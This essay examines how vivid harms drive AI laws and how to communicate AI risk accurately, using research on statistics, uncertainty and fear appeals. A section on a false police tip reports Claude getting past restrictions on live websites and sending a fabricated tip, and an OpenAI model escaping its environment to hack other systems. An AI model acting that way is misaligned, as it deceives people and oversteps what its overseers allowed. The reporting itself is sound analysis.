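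A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower replacement bill on catastrophic risk, after a panel of experts he had appointed reported on the subject. Two weeks after that, he vetoed AB 1064, the stricter bill on children's chatbots, which was backed by grieving parents. These decisions reversed the pattern of 2024, when he had approved bills on a visible harm and rejected one on catastrophe. The bills' requirements explain his decisions better than the vividness of the harms does.

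New York's legislature passed its own bill on catastrophic AI risk, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

| Law | What drew attention to the harm | Time until signature | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death | 12 months | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, suicide protocols | In force, with new rules for children to come |
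| Adam's Law (California) | Lawsuit over Adam Raine's death | 12 months | Age checks, risk assessments, audits | Takes effect January 2027, most duties from July |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Fake nudes of schoolgirls | About 18 months | Removal within 48 hours, criminal penalties | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | No single event | About 20 months after SB 1047's introduction | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
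| RAISE Act (New York) | No single event | About 9 months after its introduction | Safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |

The laws associated with well-known victims did not come noticeably faster than the others, but they tend to demand more. For example, platforms must delete an image, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk and report what goes wrong. Legislators may take catastrophe less seriously, or they may not know what else to require. Deleting an image is straightforward, but experts disagree about how to keep a very capable AI system under control.

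### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually Claude had run into a restriction and found a way past it. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

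That month, *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July. The tip was marked as spam. The police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the tip.

About a week after Anthropic's disclosure, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The FTC then demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned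 that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

The investigation behind the subpoenas began in the summer, before Anthropic made the false tip public, so news of the tip did not prompt it, though the order of the stories might suggest otherwise. News that an OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment and hacked other systems came out that summer. It could have prompted the FTC to act, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. The FTC was already watching AI companies. In September 2025, about two weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, it ordered seven companies to hand over information about companion chatbots.

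### Damage, revelation or image

Officials might respond to the damage an incident did, to what it revealed about future danger, or to how easily people could picture it. The false tip helps separate these because it did almost no damage. A machine interfering in a murder inquiry is easy to picture, but the police complained about the delay. They worried that a company could fail to notice for two months what its own model had done, which would be just as worrying if the model had filled in a tax form.

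According to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says that it urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If the complaint is right, the company could detect the danger but had no adequate way to act on it. The crisis rules in Adam's Law address that gap. Elliston Berry found that a deepfake victim had no quick way to get an image removed, and the 48-hour rule addresses that problem.

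In these cases, officials' demands matched what the incidents had revealed. This is weak evidence that they were reasoning well, because a panicked legislator would also want to fix the fault in the case that alarmed them. Vividness may also have determined which faults officials heard about. Hundreds of adults could have had the same experience as Adam Raine without anyone proposing a law, if their families never sued or no newspaper covered them.

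### Films and presidents

Fiction can show people a disaster that has never happened. In October 1983, Ronald Reagan previewed *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their countries' medium-range nuclear missiles. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the film as a success in changing both public opinion and policy.

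The diary is good evidence of how Reagan felt but not of why he signed a treaty. In the same entry, he concluded that the United States had to keep its deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Days after the broadcast, new American missiles began arriving in West Germany. By 1987, he also had a Soviet leader willing to negotiate.

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that *The Day After* drew on real memories. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. A film about losing control of AI has no such memories to draw on.

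Another film had a clearer effect on Reagan. That June he had seen *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan asked his most senior general whether this could happen. The general looked into it and told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The film seems to have prompted Reagan's question, but he signed the directive after experts had answered it.

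The best-known example involving AI is weaker. When Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

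Biden already had other reasons to worry about AI. He had seen fake AI images of himself, heard a demonstration of voice cloning, and met the heads of AI companies that May. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced that it was drafting an executive order. The order would very likely have existed without the film, though the film may have made Biden more interested in it. Reporters also have little reason to mention films that don't affect presidents, so such anecdotes make fiction look more influential than it is. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

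### Why a law may follow a tragedy

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran offer a theory of how lawmakers come to overreact. They describe how a claim about a danger can spread because people keep hearing it. Some people believe it because others seem to, and some who doubt it keep quiet for fear of looking callous. Activists and journalists can speed this up by publicising striking cases. Politicians then face demands for action that may rest on very little evidence.

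Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. It became a national scandal in 1978 and helped lead to an expensive federal clean-up law two years later. They argue that scientists never found good evidence of serious harm to residents' health.

Parts of the chatbot story fit this theory. A few deaths received enormous coverage, and it is hard to vote against a bill while a bereaved mother watches. But families produced records of long conversations, which are better evidence than a rumour people believe because it is repeated. OpenAI's later estimate also confirmed that many users were discussing suicide with ChatGPT. It did not measure how often a chatbot makes things worse, so nobody can yet say whether California has done too much or too little.

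The political scientist Thomas Birkland gives a different account in *After Disaster* (1997). He studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, rare events that cause harm or suggest that greater harm may come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Such events put a problem on the agenda, but he found that they led to more action when organised groups had proposals ready. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for better policy on earthquakes, while there was much less of one for hurricanes. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed a law on oil spills that it had debated for more than a decade.

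The TAKE IT DOWN Act resembles the oil-spill law. Members of Congress had been trying since at least 2016 to make it a federal crime to share real intimate images without consent. Deepfakes of schoolgirls gave them a new chance, and the act covers both real and fake images. It was both a quick reaction to the vivid harm in Berry's case and a late response to an older harm.

Organised lobbying makes it even harder to tell from a tragedy and the final vote what legislators felt. Campaigners and the companies that a law would regulate often help to shape it. In January 2026, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which had proposed rival ballot measures on children and chatbots in California, agreed to back a joint one. Companies may support a law because they share the public's concern, expect something worse without it, or can bear its costs more easily than smaller competitors.

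Vivid harms also often fail to produce laws. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread across X, and one post had about 47 million views before the company removed it. Within a week, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims sue. The Senate passed it that July, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Robert Williams's arrest in front of his family was just as easy to picture. To settle his lawsuit, Detroit's police agreed four years later to limit their use of facial recognition, but Congress had still passed no law on the subject. Congress also passed no law on driverless cars after Elaine Herzberg's death.

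Laws can also pass without a vivid case of harm. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and no tragedy prompted SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. This fits what happened to California's two bills on catastrophic AI risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 required much less of developers, and Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it.

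## Ways to communicate AI risk without distorting it

People have to understand how likely a risk is before they can weigh it sensibly. For decades, medical researchers have compared ways of explaining odds. They have found some much clearer than others, though a clearer explanation doesn't always change what people do.

### Numbers people can follow

An accurate statistic can make a small change look large. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast cancer screening, which reduces the risk of dying from the disease by 25%. That is one fewer death per 1,000 women, because only about four in 1,000 would have died without screening. The 25% is a relative reduction, which leaves out how large the risk was to begin with. A claim that AI doubles the chance of a biological attack also omits the starting risk. It could mean a rise from 1% to 2%, or from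 one in a million to two in a million.

*Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 review about explaining the risk of broken bones, reports that people understand natural frequencies, such as "4 out of 1,000 women like you", more easily than percentages, partly because natural frequencies name the group in question. A percentage can leave unclear what group it refers to. In 2005, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Many thought it would rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day, but it means that rain falls on 30% of days like tomorrow.

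An icon array shows a frequency as a picture, such as 100 small figures with four coloured in. According to *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, icon arrays have significant advantages over bar graphs and pie charts, and may particularly help people who are bad with numbers. They also show the people who are unharmed, which makes it harder to picture only the victims.

People may understand a risk better without changing their behaviour. *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention* reviews ways to tell people their risk of heart disease. In one trial it describes, 57% of patients who received their risk as a percentage found the information clearly presented, compared with 29% of those who only learned about risk factors, but the two groups' habits and blood pressure did not differ. In another trial, people who saw a risk ratio worried more and were more inclined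 to change how they lived than people who saw a percentage, even though a risk ratio, as a form of relative risk, conveys less about the size of the risk.

Natural frequencies can change choices too, even among experts. In 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41% refused, compared with 21% of those who read that the patient had a 20% chance of becoming violent. The frequency seems to have made the first group picture violent patients.

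Comparisons with familiar risks are popular but have less evidence behind them. In 1990, Emilie Roth and colleagues asked people to judge 14 comparisons that a chemical plant manager might use to explain the plant's dangers. A manual's predictions of which ones people would find acceptable bore little relation to their judgments. A numerically correct comparison can also mislead. For example, one set of forecasts implies that AI extinction is about half as dangerous to Americans as driving. That comparison suggests a steady number of deaths each year, but the forecasts describe a small chance that everyone dies at once.

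Natural frequencies are also hard to apply to catastrophe, because they need a group of similar cases. Officials can count crashes per million miles, but human extinction from AI could happen only once, so it has no such rate. "Two in 100 possible futures" expresses how strongly someone believes that AI will cause extinction, though it sounds like a count. Communicators who use the phrase should make clear whose belief it is.

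### Uncertainty and trust

Many official reports describe probabilities in words instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its words, so that "very likely" means a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" a chance below 10%. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed Americans sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. The answers varied widely and were much closer to 50% than the definitions allowed, even among people who had the definitions in front of them.

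In 2014, Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries. Printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Without numbers, someone who reads that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely" may assume a much higher probability than the writer meant.

Communicators may avoid giving a range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether it does. In the first, some people read, for example, that an official report had put the number of unemployed people in the UK at 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat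 higher or lower.

| What readers saw beside the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| A statement of uncertainty in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The table gives average changes across the four experiments, in standard deviations. A range slightly reduced trust in the number and barely reduced trust in its source, while a vague sentence reduced both more. In a fifth experiment, with 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article, a range did not measurably reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same when they tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people.

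Some people react badly when a risk is given as a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around a figure, people thought the figure about equally uncertain, perhaps because they had no way of telling whether a range was wide or narrow. This result received less attention but matters more for AI, because readers might react in much the same way to "between 1% and 3%" and "between 0.1% and 50%", even though the first would mean that experts know a good deal about the risk and the second that they know very little.

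These experiments were also about present facts, such as how many people were out of work. Uncertainty about AI catastrophe concerns the future, and much of it is disagreement among experts. In a 2020 review, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that news of disagreement among scientists tended to have worse effects on audiences than technical uncertainty such as a margin of error. Admitting uncertainty may therefore reduce trust more when the subject is AI than when it is unemployment. But leaving out the disagreement makes the evidence look firmer than it is.

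### Why the odds don't cure fear of flying

Even people who understand the odds may stay afraid. Therapists who treat fear of flying rely mainly on exposure, in which patients repeatedly face planes, airports or simulated flights until the fear subsides.

*Do Self-Statements Enhance the Effectiveness of Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy?* (Krijn, Emmelkamp and colleagues, 2007) summarises a trial by Andreas Mühlberger and colleagues. Some participants had only an hour of cognitive therapy, in which they examined their catastrophic thoughts about flying. Others had the same therapy and then took virtual flights. Six months later, only those who had taken the virtual flights were less afraid. The trial had only 45 participants, according to The Psychologist.

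In another trial that Krijn and colleagues describe, patients had virtual flights along with relaxation training and lessons on how planes work and how safe they are. They did better than a placebo group on four of five measures, though most of the differences had disappeared after six months. This trial can't show whether the flights or the lessons helped. But *Virtual reality exposure in the treatment of fear of flying* (2008), a review, concluded that exposure worked whether or not patients also had such lessons. Virtual flights seem to work about as well as real exposure, according to the six trials in *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders*.

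None of these trials gave a group only crash statistics, so they don't measure exactly how much statistics alone can help. They do suggest that correcting a frightened person's thoughts is a weak treatment compared with letting them experience a flight. However, *Processes Contributing to the Maintenance of Flying Phobia* notes that many people are still distressed after several safe flights.

Exposure can also reduce fear that is justified. A patient becomes calmer because nothing bad happens on their flights, but most flights would end safely even if flying were a thousand times more dangerous. Therapists can justify the treatment because crash records show that flying is safe, but years of harmless chatbot use could calm people about AI in the same way without comparable evidence that AI is safe.

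### Fear and what to do about it

Campaigners, unlike therapists, usually want people to be worried enough to act. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people to test whether frightening messages work. On average, these messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. The effect was 0.43 when the message also said that the recommended action worked or that people were able to take it, and 0.21 when it said neither.

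Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons to study the two kinds of reassurance separately. Frightening messages influenced people's actions or intentions more when they included a statement that the recommended action works, for instance that a vaccine is the best protection against tetanus. Telling people they could take the action made no detectable difference.

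Very frightening messages do not seem to work better than moderately frightening ones, judging by the 21 samples that allowed a comparison. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no circumstances in which fear backfired on average, but it can backfire in individual studies. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

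Most of this research measures what people think or intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people who saw the same information without the frightening content.

This research is also mostly about health, where individuals can protect themselves, for example by getting vaccinated. The actions available against AI risk are mostly political and depend on what many other people do, so a campaigner has to explain how a proposed law would reduce the danger. In the Oxford master's student's experiment with frightening and hopeful articles, people who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, which suggests that such explanations matter for AI. They also have to be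 accurate, because promising that one law will keep everyone safe distorts the risk as much as exaggerating the threat does.

### One estimate written four ways

Suppose a panel of 40 specialists estimates the chance that AI causes a disaster killing at least a million people by 2045, if safety rules stay as they are. The median estimate is 2%, and the middle half of the estimates range from 1% to 6%. A communicator could report this hypothetical result in several ways.

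1. **Bare percentage:** "There is a 2% risk of an AI disaster."
2. **Frequency with a range and time horizon:** "Imagine 100 futures that all begin with today's safety rules. A typical specialist on the panel expects AI to kill at least a million people by 2045 in 2 of them, and not in the other 98. Half the panel gave answers between 1 and 6. A quarter went lower and a quarter higher."
3. **Story alone:** "In January 2041, the AI that runs the power grid locks its engineers out. Maya carries her father down eleven flights of stairs in the dark. By the time the heating comes back, a million people have frozen."
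4. **Story with the number:** the same story, followed by the frequency and the sentence "This is only one of the ways it could happen, so this particular story is less likely than 2 in 100."

Readers who see only the percentage don't learn what counts as a disaster, when it might happen or who made the estimate. Their own estimates would probably move towards 2%, which would be a decrease for many Americans, but their concern would probably change little.

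The frequency should help people understand the panel's view best, while only slightly reducing their trust in the panel. It might also worry them slightly more than the percentage would, as it worried the psychologists who were deciding whether to discharge a patient. An icon array with 98 blank figures could reduce that effect.

The story alone would probably raise concern, but experiments on vividness suggest it would do so only slightly more than a plain description of the same disaster. Its effect on readers' estimates of how likely such a disaster is would be harder to predict, because it gives no figure and its details make it seem more believable while making it less likely to happen. Maya's night on the stairs is not evidence of how often grids fail, so if readers' estimates jump, the story has distorted them, unless those readers had never realised that an AI might run a grid.

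Adding the number should keep people's estimates close to the panel's, but the story may still affect how much they think the danger matters, as it does for the traveller. A picture might help. In 2005, Angela Fagerlin, Catharine Wang and Peter Ubel asked people to choose between two heart treatments after reading patients' stories, and the stories had less influence when an icon array showed the success rates. Nobody has tested all four versions with an AI risk, so these are predictions from research on other subjects.

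### How reports, books and demonstrations describe the risk

The best-known communications about AI risk rarely give a number for catastrophe, and they differ greatly in what they offer instead.

| Communication | Probability of catastrophe | Conditions | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | None for loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, 2025 | In words only | Yes, in detail | Yes, in a separate outside review |
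| *AI 2027* | None for its endings, but forecasts for key dates | One chain of events with two endings | Some, mostly in supplements |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Near certainty, in words | Yes, in the title | Mainly to answer objections |
| A senator's cloned voice, 2023 | None | None | None |

The International AI Safety Report is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. It explains which capabilities an AI system would need before people could lose control of it, and says that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. That is accurate, but a table of estimates from named experts would also show readers whether the estimates range from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 90%.

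Company reports tend to describe risk in words. In 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its users' or developers' wishes, and called it "very low, but not completely negligible". One reader might take that phrase to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 100,000. The documentation behind it is much better. Anthropic set out its assumptions at length, and the evaluation group METR published a review that agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument. OpenAI's reports classify some models as having "High" capability in areas such as biology. The label describes what a model might help someone do, but readers could easily mistake it for a high chance that someone will do it.

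*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In one ending, AI companies race ahead and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the companies slow down and humans keep control, though only a few people hold power. Supplements give probability distributions for the dates of milestones such as an AI that outperforms the best programmers. Many readers will remember the year in the title, but Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, and some co-authors' medians were later. Readers who took 2027 as the central forecast drew a conclusion that the supplements didn't support.

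*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out that September. It argues that if anyone uses methods like today's to build an AI far more capable than people, everyone on Earth will die. The book includes a long story about an AI called Sable, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as an illustration because they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route to it. The title is conditional, so readers who take it to mean that everyone is certain to die have misread it.

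Demonstrations are the most vivid way to communicate AI risk and usually come with the least context. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing by playing a speech in an imitation of his voice. ChatGPT had written the words, and software trained on his speeches had spoken them. He then asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. The same spring, the biochemist Rocco Casagrande took a box of test tubes to the White House. They held ingredients that someone might use to start a pandemic, and he brought them to show officials what a chatbot had helped him plan.

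Both demonstrations were good evidence that something was possible, but they couldn't show how often anyone would do it or how much harder it would have been without AI. A presenter could fix much of this by also saying what a person could do with an ordinary search engine and how many known attacks have used the method.

### The dispute over strategy

People who agree that AI could be catastrophic still disagree about how to talk about the risk. Each of their strategies could distort it in a different way.

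Advocates of vivid stories think people neglect AI risk because they can't picture it. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and Noetel suggest replacing a standard puzzle about asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell with the image of billions of AIs earning money and renting more computers. They concede that vivid stories can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done with nuclear power. Their experiment measured only whether concern rose, so it can't show whether people became too concerned.

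This strategy is harder to judge because the surveys show that the public gives AI a low priority but already estimates a higher chance of catastrophe than AI researchers do. A story that raised both the priority and the estimate might bring people's priorities closer to what their own estimates justify, but move those estimates further from the researchers'. Giving the researchers' figures beside the story would reduce this risk.

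Trippenbach and colleagues prefer to campaign on jobs and children. They think worry about these everyday harms can create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They observe that Adam Raine's suicide leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, but still recommend stories like his "regardless of how common they may be". This part of their method distorts the risk by definition. A campaigner could tell the same story and add that nobody yet knows how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

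Campaigning on one harm to win a policy aimed at another is a separate problem. For example, a campaigner who mainly fears losing control of AI might call for independent audits but talk only about AI's danger to children. If the audits would protect children and the campaign describes that danger accurately, it doesn't lead people to overestimate the risk. Hiding the main motive may still be wrong, and supporters who find out may feel used. But if the audits would do nothing for children, the campaign misleads people about what they are supporting.

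The strategy can also fail to achieve its goal, because politicians tend to write laws for the harm that voters complained about. The protections for children in California's Adam's Law, for example, would not stop a company from losing control of a model inside its own laboratory.

In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued that campaigners should say openly what they fear, because people take the danger more seriously when speakers describe it plainly and without embarrassment. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt this. They expect the book's title to make people defensive because it reminds them of death. But Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from the theory behind this argument and found support for none of them. Frightening messages that mentioned death still worked on average, though most were about personal health.

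An advantage of bluntness is that the audience knows what the speaker believes and wants. Whether it distorts the risk depends on which evidence readers should consider. If they should judge only the book's argument, and it is sound, they should end up nearly certain. But if they should also consider that the typical AI researcher puts the chance far lower, a reader who ends up certain is too confident. A blunt speaker could avoid this problem by saying "I think this will kill us, and most researchers think it probably won't".

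Critics of frightening messages say that fear misleads people and eventually makes the speaker less credible. Some evidence supports the second claim, since readers found the Oxford student's frightening article less credible than the others. Warnings tied to a date are especially risky, because people may dismiss the whole danger if the date passes without incident, even if the forecast gave a good chance that nothing would happen by then.

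Others object that fear of AI benefits AI companies. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that large companies were promoting fear of extinction to bring in rules that would burden their competitors. A company may also find it flattering when people believe its product could end the world. But a warning can be accurate even if it helps the person giving it, and companies also benefit when people believe there is nothing to worry about. A speaker's interests are a good reason to check the evidence and ask what the speaker left out, but they don't show in which direction a message shifts its audience's views.

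### A check to run before publishing

The Oxford student advised communicators to decide whether they want to raise people's sense of risk as far as possible or only to a certain level. Only the second aim can avoid distortion, and communicators can test whether they have achieved it by trying their message on a few hundred volunteers.

Before seeing any results, the communicator should write down what estimate the evidence in the message supports, which for the invented panel might be between 1% and 6%. Volunteers then estimate the probability of the same outcome by the same date, read either the message or, as a control, something unrelated, and estimate again. The table gives invented results for 100 readers of each version.

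| Readers' estimates | Below 1% | 1% to 6% | Above 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| After the frequency with a range | 15 | 60 | 25 |
| After the story alone | 10 | 25 | 65 |

Here the frequency has moved both people who underestimated the risk and people who overestimated it closer to the range the evidence supports. The story has reduced the number of people who underestimate the risk, which its author might count as a success, but it has also increased the number who overestimate it. An average would hide this, because if half the readers ended at 0% and half at 10%, the average would be 5%, which is inside the range even though no reader's estimate was.

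The volunteers should also say how sure they are. The panel's members disagreed, so a reader who is certain that the answer is exactly 2% has misunderstood them. Asking everyone again two weeks later would show which effects last. In one of the heart disease trials, 65% of people could recall their result immediately, but only 32% could two weeks later.

Testing whether a message distorts people's priorities requires a different comparison, since no panel can say where AI ought to rank. One group of volunteers could read the message and then rank AI among problems such as pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. A second group would read the same message together with equally clear estimates for the other problems, and have time to think before ranking them. If the first group ranks AI much higher than the second, the message has led people to give AI a higher priority than they would after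 considering the other risks. A much lower ranking would mean the message had not worried them enough.
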